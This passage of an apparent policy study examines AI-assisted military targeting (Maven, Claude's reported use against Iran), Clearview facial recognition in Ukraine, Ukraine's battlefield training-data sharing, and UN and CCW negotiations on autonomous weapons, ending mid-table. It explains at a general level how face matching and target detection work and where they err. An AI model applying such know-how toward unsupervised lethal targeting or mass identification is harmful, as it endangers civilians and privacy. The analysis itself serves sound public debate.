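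Comparing the same country at different times helps a little. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a helicopter strike on the vehicle killed two farm workers, and a third man lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. The fight against the Islamic State had far more foreign support than the war with Iran, but the raid killed far fewer civilians than the Minab attack, and few people knew that Maven was involved. Secrecy and the small number of deaths may therefore explain the weaker reaction better than foreign support does.

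Shabibi found no evidence for the claim that Maven had reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. This weakens the argument that governments should accept AI-assisted targeting because it protects civilians. It doesn't prove that Maven increased harm, since civilian deaths also depend on how much an army bombs and where.

### Whether Ukraine's example helped the later users

American and Israeli officials do not appear to have defended their targeting software by citing Ukraine's. Cooper argued that AI let American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react." Israel appealed to international law and compared some of its practices to other countries', saying that its rule on who counts as a lawful target matched that of "all law-abiding countries" and that its unguided bombs were standard equipment in developed militaries. It made no such comparison for AI because it denied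 using AI to identify militants.

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* comes closest to making a precedent argument. It lists Ukraine, Britain, Russia and China among the militaries where AI has become integral to targeting. The list could make American practice seem more normal, but because it includes Russia and China, that effect doesn't depend on Ukraine's good reputation.

Ukraine's experience has also served as a warning. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the Minab attack had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Shabibi cites Ukrainian drones and Israeli targeting software together as examples of AI warfare. If more people link the two, Ukraine's systems could lose some of their good reputation without Israel's becoming more acceptable.

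The war with Iran is also a poor example of success for others to copy. By July Cooper had told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. In March, before the war's outcome was clear, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record," which gives it long-term status. This suggests that faster targeting was reason enough to adopt the software, whether or not it helped win the war.

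The war revived public criticism of AI-assisted targeting. RUSI described a furor over reports of Claude's involvement and quick comparisons with Gaza. Hudson wanted the United States to require a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would restrict how armies use targeting software without banning it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

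Autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance remained more contested uses of AI, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows. According to Klare, the Pentagon barred Anthropic because it refused to work on either. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. According to *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026), the military reportedly used Claude in the attack on Iran even though President Trump had told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic.

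By then, Claude had been part of Maven for more than a year. The system could generate and rank lists of targets, including people such as senior commanders, and Klare does not include this among the uses he says Anthropic refused. Among weapons uses, the company therefore objected only to those without human approval, even though officers may have only seconds to give that approval. Its refusal did little to keep AI out of the American military, which recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace Anthropic.

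## Facial recognition and battlefield data in Ukraine

When the American facial recognition company Clearview AI offered its services to Ukraine in March 2022, privacy groups had already complained about it to European regulators. Officials and courts kept ruling on the company throughout the war. Their rulings are better evidence of whether use by a widely supported country softened official objections than anything available for targeting software.

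### How Clearview works and why regulators objected

Clearview's programs find and copy images of human faces on public web pages, according to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). Software converts each face into a set of numbers describing its features. When a customer uploads a photo, the software converts that face in the same way, finds the closest matches and returns links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal a name, a hometown and a social media profile.

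Hoan Ton-That, who led Clearview when the war began, said countries have the fingerprints and DNA of their own citizens, "but you don't have a database of your enemies." Clearview had something close to one in its images from the Russian social network VKontakte. It told Ukraine that it had more than 2 billion of these, out of 10 billion images in total, according to IT Pro's *Ukraine given access to Clearview AI's controversial facial recognition tech*.

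Clearview had not told the people in its database that it was using their pictures. Privacy groups filed complaints in several countries in May 2021, and several regulators then fined the company, according to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025). Britain's Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 for collecting images of UK residents and letting its customers search them. By late 2023, authorities in Austria, France, Greece and Italy had also found Clearview's practices illegal.

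### What Ukraine used it for

Ton-That wrote to Ukrainian officials within days of the invasion, offering free access and training. The defense ministry began using the system on 12 March 2022, according to Fabiani's *Ukraine begins using Clearview AI’s facial recognition technology against Russia* (2022). That April, The New York Times reported more than 200 accounts at five agencies and more than 5,000 searches, according to IAPP's *Facial recognition use amid Russian invasion of Ukraine raises privacy concerns* (2022). Ukrainian officials later told The Washington Post that they had run more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russians, FindBiometrics reported.

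*Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* (Bergengruen, TIME, November 2023) gives the fullest account. By then, more than 1,500 officials at 18 agencies were using Clearview. The company said Ukraine had run at least 350,000 searches, or about 17,500 a month. Ukraine had reportedly used it to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. That is about two identifications for every three searches, which is high given that officials also searched for children, travelers and Ukrainian suspects. Both the company and the government had reason to present the system as a success.

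Ukraine's interior ministry used the matches to build a public website naming dead Russian soldiers, so that their families could find them and Moscow would have more trouble hiding its losses. The site listed more than 71,000 people by mid-November 2023. Officials also used the system to look for infiltrators at checkpoints and to help people who had lost their identity papers.

Prosecutors responsible for Crimea had struggled for years to identify low-ranking members of a militia that helped Russia occupy the peninsula. With Clearview they quickly identified more than 70, and the authorities could arrest them if they entered Ukrainian-held territory. The prosecutors also searched family photos on Russian social media and found 198 Ukrainian children whom Russians had taken from orphanages and shelters, along with the adults who had adopted them.

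Some uses of Clearview had little to do with the war. An official at Ukraine's State Bureau of Investigation told Bergengruen that it had helped identify drug dealers and had become "an integral part of our work."

### Whether Ukraine made Clearview more acceptable

Clearview's Ton-That believed the technology's use in the war would win over people who found the company creepy. He told Bergengruen that the technology "only really is appreciated in times of crisis." When he visited Ukraine in April 2023, officials gave him medals and letters of thanks.

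Ukraine's use of Clearview did not stop Britain's Information Commissioner from fining the company three months into the war, even though Britain was one of Ukraine's strongest supporters. Clearview got that decision overturned in October 2023, when a tribunal found that data protection law did not cover the company because it worked only for foreign governments, according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*. The tribunal's reasoning would have applied to work for any foreign government, however unpopular.

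In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that outcome, ruling that the law did apply, and sent the case back for a decision on the fine itself (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026 (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). The company argued that it does not monitor anyone's behavior and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). Neither argument depends on how Ukraine used the system.

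Authorities elsewhere stayed strict too. In July 2026 an American appeals court threw out a settlement between Clearview and people who accused it of misusing their photos, partly because the deal offered them "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. Austria's data protection authority ruled against the police, who had compared a protest photo with a database of more than 600,000 faces and ended up investigating an innocent person. epicenter.works, whose complaint began the case, describes it in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*.

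The rulings have done little to stop Clearview. Its database has grown to about 60 billion faces, and Vlačihová concludes in *60 miliard tváří* that Europe's attempt to enforce its privacy law against the company is going badly. This seems to be because regulators have trouble reaching a company based abroad, not because they have changed their minds.

Police adoption is also weak evidence for the claim, because much of it predates Ukraine's use of Clearview. More than 600 law enforcement agencies, including the FBI and US immigration enforcement, were already customers when The New York Times exposed the company in 2020. Immigration enforcement was still paying for Clearview in 2026, according to Cushing and Masnick of Techdirt. The US Bureau of Indian Affairs wanted accounts for missing-person investigations, according to *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition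 procurement* (Kimery, 2026). Neither agency appears to have cited Ukraine, and there is no clear case of another army adopting Clearview because of Ukraine's example.

The Clearview case therefore fails two of the four tests fairly clearly, since later users did not cite the precedent and regulators did not relax their policies. The case provides less evidence about unequal reactions to different users. European regulators ruled on how the company handled their residents' photos and had no authority over the Ukrainian government, so their silence about Ukraine doesn't show that they approved. The last test can't be applied because acceptance rose too little to separate the effect of Ukraine's popularity from that of the system's performance.

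Privacy regulators, however, may be hard to sway. They apply existing statutes, and companies and campaigners can challenge their decisions in court. Diplomats discussing weapons that no treaty covers are much freer to let sympathy influence them.

### Opening the battlefield archive

Ukraine has also begun letting allies train AI on images from the war. Mykhailo Fedorov, the new defense minister, announced the plan in January 2026 and presented the data as a bargaining chip for international support, The Decoder reported. Ukrainian companies already had access to a similar system, the Brave1 Dataroom, which was built on Palantir software and focused at first on intercepting drones. More than 100 of them were using it by June, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*.

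Foreign partners use a separate platform, Avengers Labs. It holds 5 million frames in which people have marked and named the objects. Most of the frames come from the Delta command network. The terms became more specific over the year.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| March | Allies in general | May train models but not take the videos away |
| August and September | Britain, the first foreign government | Up to a dozen companies to propose projects; data anonymized and delayed; no downloads |
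| November | Denmark | May train its own models and involve Danish companies and researchers; no direct access to the dataset |

The March terms come from Steckler and Winter-Levy's *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (2026). The British terms come from Livingstone's *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026), and the Danish terms come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026).

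Steckler and Winter-Levy explain that a country loses its leverage once it hands over its data. By keeping the videos, Ukraine gives partners a reason to come back, especially since old footage loses value as the fighting changes. They add that the United States and Israel have their own combat data, though mostly from fighting weaker opponents.

Sympathy plays a clearer part here than it did with Clearview. Britain's defense secretary, Wes Streeting, called Ukraine "the frontline of freedom for us all" when he announced the British access. According to B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026), Denmark's defense minister, Jeppe Bruus, said Ukraine led the way in battlefield technology and that learning from it was very valuable, though the circumstances were sad. Neither government could easily have made such a deal with Russia, even if Russia had offered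 better footage.

But a country can work with Ukraine without accepting weapons that choose their own targets. B.T. noted that the Danish government did not say which military tasks its models would perform. A model trained on this footage could warn soldiers of an approaching drone, suggest targets to an officer or steer a weapon without human supervision.

### How data carries a practice with it

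People who prepare training data draw a box around each object in a frame and label it, for example as a tank or as infantry. Developers then adjust the model until its own boxes and labels match. A British or Danish model trained on Ukrainian labels will tend to use the same categories and repeat any mistakes. If labelers marked every person on one stretch of the front as infantry because almost everyone there was a soldier, the model would have no examples of civilians from that place.

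Even with correct labels, a model may work less well somewhere else. The software in the earlier example finds 70 percent of enemy vehicles and wrongly marks 5 percent of all others, but the share of its marks that are wrong depends heavily on where an army uses it.

| Setting | Enemy vehicles among 1,000 | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Share of marks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 500 | 350 | 25 | About 7% |
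| Town with a few hidden launchers | 10 | 7 | About 50 | About 88% |

An officer who had learned on the front line to trust the software could make serious mistakes in the town.

Ukraine's footage does not come with its rule that a person must verify targets, so each partner has to write its own. Livingstone reported that British officials particularly want technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. Some of that may only be navigation software, but no one can stop a drone that is operating without communications. An army could therefore adopt Ukraine's methods without the restriction that Ukraine says it applies to them.

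Partners can reduce these problems by adding their own footage and testing the results at home, but they may find it harder to check the labels if they can't handle the dataset directly. Developers also doubt that the data suits every task. One Ukrainian developer, who goes by Jack, said in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that spotting a Shahed from far away is a different problem from following a small quadcopter at 200 meters. Others complained of inconsistent quality, which would limit how much of Ukraine's practice spreads this way.

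War data can also be used for domestic surveillance. The British fiber-optic sensor project, which uses Ukrainian data, will protect a defense site from "protestors and hostile actors" and could later guard airports, prisons and railways, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026). People who support arming Ukraine have not necessarily agreed to these domestic uses.

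### Accountability, error and use after the war

Facial recognition gave Ukraine evidence that was hard to get any other way. It helped identify militiamen so that prosecutors could charge them, and locate children so that their families could ask for their return. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* argues more broadly that Ukraine has combined wartime AI with legal safeguards, and that democracies which refuse to develop military AI would leave its development to Russia and others. But it acknowledges that Ukraine's plan for regulating AI does not explicitly cover military use, and that the human rights assessment Ukraine is testing was not designed for it.

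Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes at this scale. Clearview says it identifies people with 99.85 percent accuracy. If that held for all 350,000 searches, about 525 would have been wrong, and officials sometimes searched with grainy pictures of burned faces. A mistake could mean telling a family that a living son is dead, or detaining the wrong person at a checkpoint. In *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’*, Lennon reports a warning from Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch that facial recognition may fail to correctly identify people with different skin tones.

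Ton-That told The Record that Clearview requires users to enter a case number and a type of crime before each search, and that an administrator at each agency can review the searches. These controls make it easier to catch an officer who looks up a neighbor. They don't address the lack of consent from the people in the database or limit what a government may investigate.

Tetiana Avdieieva, a human rights lawyer in Kyiv, told Bergengruen that supporters were using the war to justify a worldwide breach of personal data. She worried that the authorities could later use such tools against activists. Fedorov had already suggested in April 2023 that Clearview could help with customs and banking. According to The Cairo Review, Ukraine's interior ministry has since proposed a national video system that would identify people in real time in public spaces, schools and clinics, and keep their data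 for up to 15 years.

Juan Espindola, a researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, expects Ukraine's choices after the war to influence how other countries treat privacy in a crisis. So far there are more signs of other countries' views putting pressure on Ukraine. Ukraine wants to join the European Union, and Ukrainian civil society groups warn that relying on a company that several member states consider illegal could hurt the country's chances of joining.

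## What states said and voted while the technology spread

If Ukraine's use of military AI had made autonomous weapons acceptable, governments should have become less willing to restrict them, and Ukraine's supporters should have changed most. One way to check is to look at what governments did at the UN, where they voted on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2026, and in Geneva, where they worked on a draft text for most of that time.

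### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, votes each autumn on a resolution about autonomous weapons. The full Assembly votes on it a few weeks later.

| Year | Where | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Full Assembly | 152 |
| 2024 | First Committee | 161 |
| 2024 | Full Assembly | 166 |
| 2025 | First Committee | 156 |
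| 2025 | Full Assembly | 164 |
| 2026 | First Committee | 163 |

The first and third figures come from Podar's *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (2024). The committee figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The last two figures come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

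Yes votes in committee fell from 161 in 2024 to 156 in 2025, mostly because fewer states took part. In 2024, 177 states took part and 91 percent voted in favor, with 3 against and 13 abstaining. In 2025, 169 took part and 92 percent voted in favor, with 5 against and 8 abstaining. When the full Assembly voted that December, 177 states took part again and the yes votes rose to 164.

These totals don't show how each government voted, but they limit how many of Ukraine's supporters could have turned against the resolution. The UN has 193 members, so at most 29 did not vote yes in December 2025. Even if all 29 were among the 141 states that condemned Russia's invasion in March 2022, at least 112 of those 141 backed the resolution. Only 13 states voted no or abstained.

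Austria and 30 other states, including Moldova and Belgium, sponsored the 2025 resolution. Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states did not, but this is weak evidence of their views, since Britain, France and Germany did not sponsor it either.

The United States and Russia both opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which the committee approved by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States had also voted with Russia against Ukraine's own resolution in February 2025, so sympathy for Ukraine is unlikely to explain its position on the AI resolution.

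A yes vote on the autonomous weapons resolution commits a government to very little. The 2025 text asked members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation." Stop Killer Robots was disappointed that it did not call for treaty talks to begin. Even a government that wanted no treaty could vote for it, so governments' statements in Geneva are better evidence of their positions.

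### The draft text

In 2023 the CCW's members asked their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the result would be legally binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 that became known as the rolling text. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. It worked from this draft for the last two and a half years and adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026.

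The text has two tiers, one that would ban some autonomous weapons and one that would regulate the rest. It also contains the group's first agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. On the last day of talks, according to a UN transcript, In den Bosch explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers meant it to do. People who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets themselves, but if they name only a class of targets and the software decides which objects to attack, the weapon falls within the description.

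On this reading, the description would cover the drones in Ukraine's reported 2024 test, because people chose only an area and a time, but probably not ordinary terminal guidance, where the pilot chooses the target. Because the description concerns what a weapon can do, a drone that can find its own targets might count even when a pilot is flying it. Governments agreed to this wording less than three months after the test became public, and they did not exempt the kind of weapon Ukraine reportedly used.

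They did weaken the text in other ways. In March 2026 the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care," according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The final version requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks comply with the law. It omits statements from earlier drafts that autonomous weapons should be reliable and predictable and that investigators should be able to trace what the weapons did. It also omits a reference to ethics and a requirement for a new legal review after someone modifies a system.

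Delegations assessed the result at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. France and Spain thought the two tiers remained, but Brazil thought the language on prohibitions was diluted and Cuba said the two-part approach was missing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) listed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people among the unresolved issues.

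Campaigners and journalists blamed the weakening of the text mainly on the United States and Russia. A government that had come to accept Ukraine's autonomous attacks on soldiers would have had reason to resist a ban on targeting people, but that reason would not apply to Russia, whose soldiers Ukraine was attacking.

### Growing support for negotiations

Campaigners and diplomats kept count of the states that wanted to move from discussion to negotiation.

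| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiating on the basis of the rolling text |
| March 2026 | Over 70 | The same |
| September 2026 | 76 | Moving to negotiations |
| October 2026 | 50 | A strict negotiating mandate, in a joint call |
| November 2026 | 98 | A binding instrument, or openness to one |

The counts measure different levels of support, so they don't form a single series. Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* reports that the 42 states signed a joint statement calling the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations." The 98 include states that were only open to a binding instrument, which is a much weaker commitment. Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) gives a campaign count of 130 countries in favor of a binding instrument.

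The number of states backing the call jumped to more than 70 within one week of talks in March, when a group of African states joined. Most African governments had not voted for Ukraine's resolution in February 2025, so their decision to join is poor evidence of what Ukraine's supporters thought.

News of Ukraine's test broke in June 2026, between the second and third counts, and support did not fall afterward. By September, 70 of the 76 states were CCW members, a majority of its 128 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). However, news of the Russian drone that killed three civilians also broke that summer and could have offset any tendency to be lenient toward Ukraine.

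### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW members meet every few years to review the treaty and decide what to work on next. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the Seventh Review Conference start negotiations on a new protocol. Their plan allowed 25 days of talks in 2027 and required a draft by the end of that year, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). All seven had voted in 2022 to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

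Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a slower schedule, with 30 days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The United States wanted five years of talks toward a nonbinding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia wanted to keep one observer, the European Union, from speaking. Once the discussion of weapons began, a clear majority backed the plan for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the faster plan. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had announced its count in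 *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The CCW decides by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank over the last two days. Løvold favors a treaty but gives the successive wordings in detail.

| When | What the proposal contained |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiation of a binding protocol by 2028 |
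| Thursday evening | The same plan, with "consider and formulate" as a possible substitute for "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and nonbinding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiation, by consensus, of an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force left open |
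| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate," and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. According to Jurist, members will not decide whether the text should be binding until they have drafted it. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward," while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

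Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States both got what they wanted. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was stalling in bad faith while the American delegates sought a compromise, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian report. Both accounts may be accurate, because by about 2:00 on Saturday the text no longer required a binding result, which removed one of the main American objections, but Russia still held out.

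Most members agreed to a text they disliked because Russia could veto anything stronger, so their agreement is weak evidence that a widely supported country's first use of autonomous weapons had made them more willing to accept such weapons.

### Where the main governments stood

Press accounts of the European positions conflict. On 22 October, France and Germany joined 48 other states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A month later the Guardian listed both among the countries that resisted a new law and preferred a nonbinding agreement. According to Human Rights Watch, cited in a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, France, Germany and Britain wanted to begin negotiations but leave open whether the result would be binding, which could reconcile the two accounts.

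| Government | Its statement in September | Reported position in October and November |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Did not speak | Supported or was willing to accept a new protocol |
| Britain | Wanted a mandate with "broad support" | Did not join the 50 states; wanted to leave legal force open |
| France | Could accept a mandate to negotiate, but was ready to compromise | Joined the 50; wanted to leave legal force open |
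| Germany | Wanted work on a "meaningful instrument" | Joined the 50; wanted to leave legal force open |
| China | Wanted a "mutually acceptable" mandate | Supported or was willing to accept a new protocol |

The evidence about Ukraine is the most limited. It comes from one sentence in the Guardian's report, as summarized by Bot Mutiny, that groups Ukraine with European and NATO states. If that sentence is accurate, Ukraine did not use its standing to argue for accepting autonomous weapons. It may have wanted rules that would also bind Russia, or seen little risk in supporting a protocol that Russia was likely to block.

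China's position is also hard to interpret. "Willing" could mean it would accept a protocol only if every major military power did. In September its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" but did not ask for a binding text.

Britain is the European case that best fits the claim. It is one of Ukraine's strongest supporters, was the first foreign government to gain access to Ukraine's AI training data, and was more reluctant than France or Germany to call for negotiations. But its reluctance in 2026 would support the claim only if Britain had been more supportive of binding rules before the war. Turkey and Russia, which also opposed binding rules, told the other delegations in September that their positions had not changed.

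Among the governments that spoke, support for Ukraine was a poor guide to views on autonomous weapons. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway condemned the invasion in 2022 and wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2026. South Africa and Cuba also wanted negotiations, though they had abstained on condemning the invasion. Japan, South Korea and Turkey had condemned it but resisted a binding text on the weapons. India, which had abstained, asked for more time to deliberate and warned against the "stigmatization" of new technology.

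Military ambitions seem to explain states' positions better than Ukraine's use of drones does. Reuters described the main opponents as major military nations, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Turkey, which makes the TB2 and the Kargu-2, stated for the record that the September text should not require constant human control over a weapon. Singapore supported binding rules in principle but doubted they would work without the most capable states. These governments could have taken the same positions if Ukraine had never used a drone.

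### Whether anyone cited Ukraine

At the September meeting, 26 governments spoke about autonomous weapons. None of them mentioned Ukraine's reported test or the better-documented Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia two months earlier.

Diplomatic habits in Geneva explain that silence better than sympathy for Ukraine does, because delegations didn't mention Russia's attack either, and Russia has far less international support. Delegates were there to discuss a mandate, and they needed Russia's consent. Criticizing either country could have prevented an agreement.

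When delegates mentioned combat use, they used it as an argument for rules. Ireland said the problem was becoming more acute because armies were increasingly using autonomous weapons in battle. Brazil told the November conference that the weapons "are already in use" and that governments were late in regulating them. Neither named a country, but Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that favors regulation, cited media reports of early use in Ukraine as proof that autonomous weapons were no longer science fiction.

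No government appears to have cited Ukraine's example as a reason to leave autonomous weapons unregulated, though the drafters did much of their work in November in private. In September, Russia expressed the most openly favorable view of the technology. Its delegate said autonomous weapons had "big advantages" and could reduce the harm done in war, and he wanted each state to decide for itself how people should control them. The claim would lead us to expect this argument from a popular user or its friends, but it came from an unpopular user.

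Ukraine's experience could still influence the rules indirectly. The United States proposed that governments voluntarily share how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons, and said these exchanges "would directly inform the elaboration of an instrument." India suggested something similar. States that already use the weapons would have the most to describe, and other delegations might take Ukraine's account more seriously than Russia's. That would fit Bode and Huelss's theory that norms can grow out of practice.

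### Support for rules alongside growing use

Support for negotiations grew while more armies were adopting drones with autonomous functions, possibly because visible use made rules seem more urgent, as Ireland and Brazil argued. Stop Killer Robots (2026) made the same argument in August, but also pointed to broad support for legal rules and to a draft text from which negotiations could start.

The draft could explain much of the growth even if events in Ukraine had no effect, because states couldn't call a text a good basis for negotiations before it existed. The GGE's mandate was also due to end in 2026, so governments had to say what they wanted next.

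The timing also suggests that other wars influenced support for rules. The number of supporters passed 70 during talks that began two days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Writing about that week, Varella linked the need for a treaty to AI targeting in Iran and Gaza and to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. She did not mention Ukraine, whose test was not yet public. If combat use increased demand for rules in March, it was mostly use by countries with less international sympathy than Ukraine. This would fit a milder version of the claim, in which a popular country's use doesn't reduce support for rules but an unpopular country's use increases it.

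Another explanation is that governments were saying one thing and doing another. A government risks little by calling for a treaty that Russia will probably block. In *UNGA 1C80*, a 2025 statement to the First Committee, the Netherlands recognized the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities" while asking for clear measures where existing law falls short. It was then chairing the talks on limiting those capabilities. Ukraine reportedly supported or accepted the idea of a protocol in the same year that its officials were said to be discussing looser rules at home.

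A government can want both the weapons and the rules without contradiction, however, because a two-tier treaty would let armies keep many autonomous weapons. The Netherlands said in its statement that rules would also give industry a framework for responsible innovation. A vote on banning autonomous weapons that target people would reveal more about whether governments have come to accept such attacks, but the September text left that ban out and the conference never reached the question.

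It is also unclear how long a government would keep supporting rules if it felt threatened. Fear of Russia led Finland, Poland and the Baltic states to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. That treaty already bound them by law, whereas the states calling for rules on autonomous weapons have so far not given up anything to support them.

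## When to negotiate rules and what they could cover

Governments drafting rules on autonomous weapons now face the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, the British scholar who described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, governments could easily change its course, but they know too little about its effects to decide what to change. By the time they know enough, industries and users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

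The early talks on autonomous weapons fit the first half of the dilemma. According to *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian peace organization Project Ploughshares, the weapons seemed close to science fiction when the talks began in 2014, and many governments were unsure AI would be of much military use. Delegates debated definitions and did not agree on a description of the weapons until September 2026. By then, Russia and Ukraine had reportedly both tried weapons that might fit it.

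Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse. A software update can remove a drone's ability to choose targets as easily as add it. But an army that has trained fewer pilots because software does their work can't make up the shortage with an update.

### Early, late or just after a disaster

Advocates of early rules want to act before armies have much to give up. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups made this case before the November conference, and that armies had not yet deployed autonomous weapons widely. Advocates usually cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as an example.

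Early rules can also fail to cover the methods armies later use. The 1899 declaration on gas covered only projectiles, but Germany released its chlorine at Ypres from cylinders. A rule written in 2014 for large robots that search for targets on their own might not have covered a cheap quadcopter that needs a pilot until the last few minutes of its flight.

Russia argues that no new rules are needed. Its delegate said in September 2026 that he saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions because existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, according to the United Nations transcript. But Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that most governments at the November conference thought the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

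The two sides disagree mainly about what existing law requires of people. The law forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, but it does not specify how close to the attack a person must judge whether the harm would be excessive. One government could say that a commander made that judgment by choosing an area an hour earlier, and another could say that someone must look at each target. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches" if governments don't settle such questions together.

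Waiting for evidence would make more sense if armies were collecting and sharing it. Autonomous weapons might hit fewer civilians than piloted ones, but Gerald Mako warned in Small Wars Journal that they may leave few records. Governments that want to wait therefore have good reason to support record-keeping now.

Others expect governments to act only after visible harm. Israel used cluster munitions across southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006, mostly in the last days of the war, and within six months governments met in Oslo to begin work on a ban. Unexploded submunitions lay in fields where people could photograph them, and they kept causing casualties during the negotiations. AI's role in causing harm may be harder to see, because an autonomous drone that kills the wrong person may leave wreckage much like a piloted drone's. Investigators and journalists still disagree about what part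 AI played in Minab.

Governments failed to act before the full-scale war, so Ukraine's example can't explain that failure. Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, reported that Russia and the United States blocked progress at the review conference that ended in December 2021, two months before the invasion. That conference agreed to only ten days of further talks in 2022.

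### How governments made the mine and cluster munition treaties

Both treaties followed disappointing results in the CCW. In May 1996 its members tightened the rules on mines but did not ban antipersonnel mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Ten years later, CCW members failed to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, and Norway started a separate process.

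| Treaty | Start of the process | Text agreed | Opened for signature | Months from start to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
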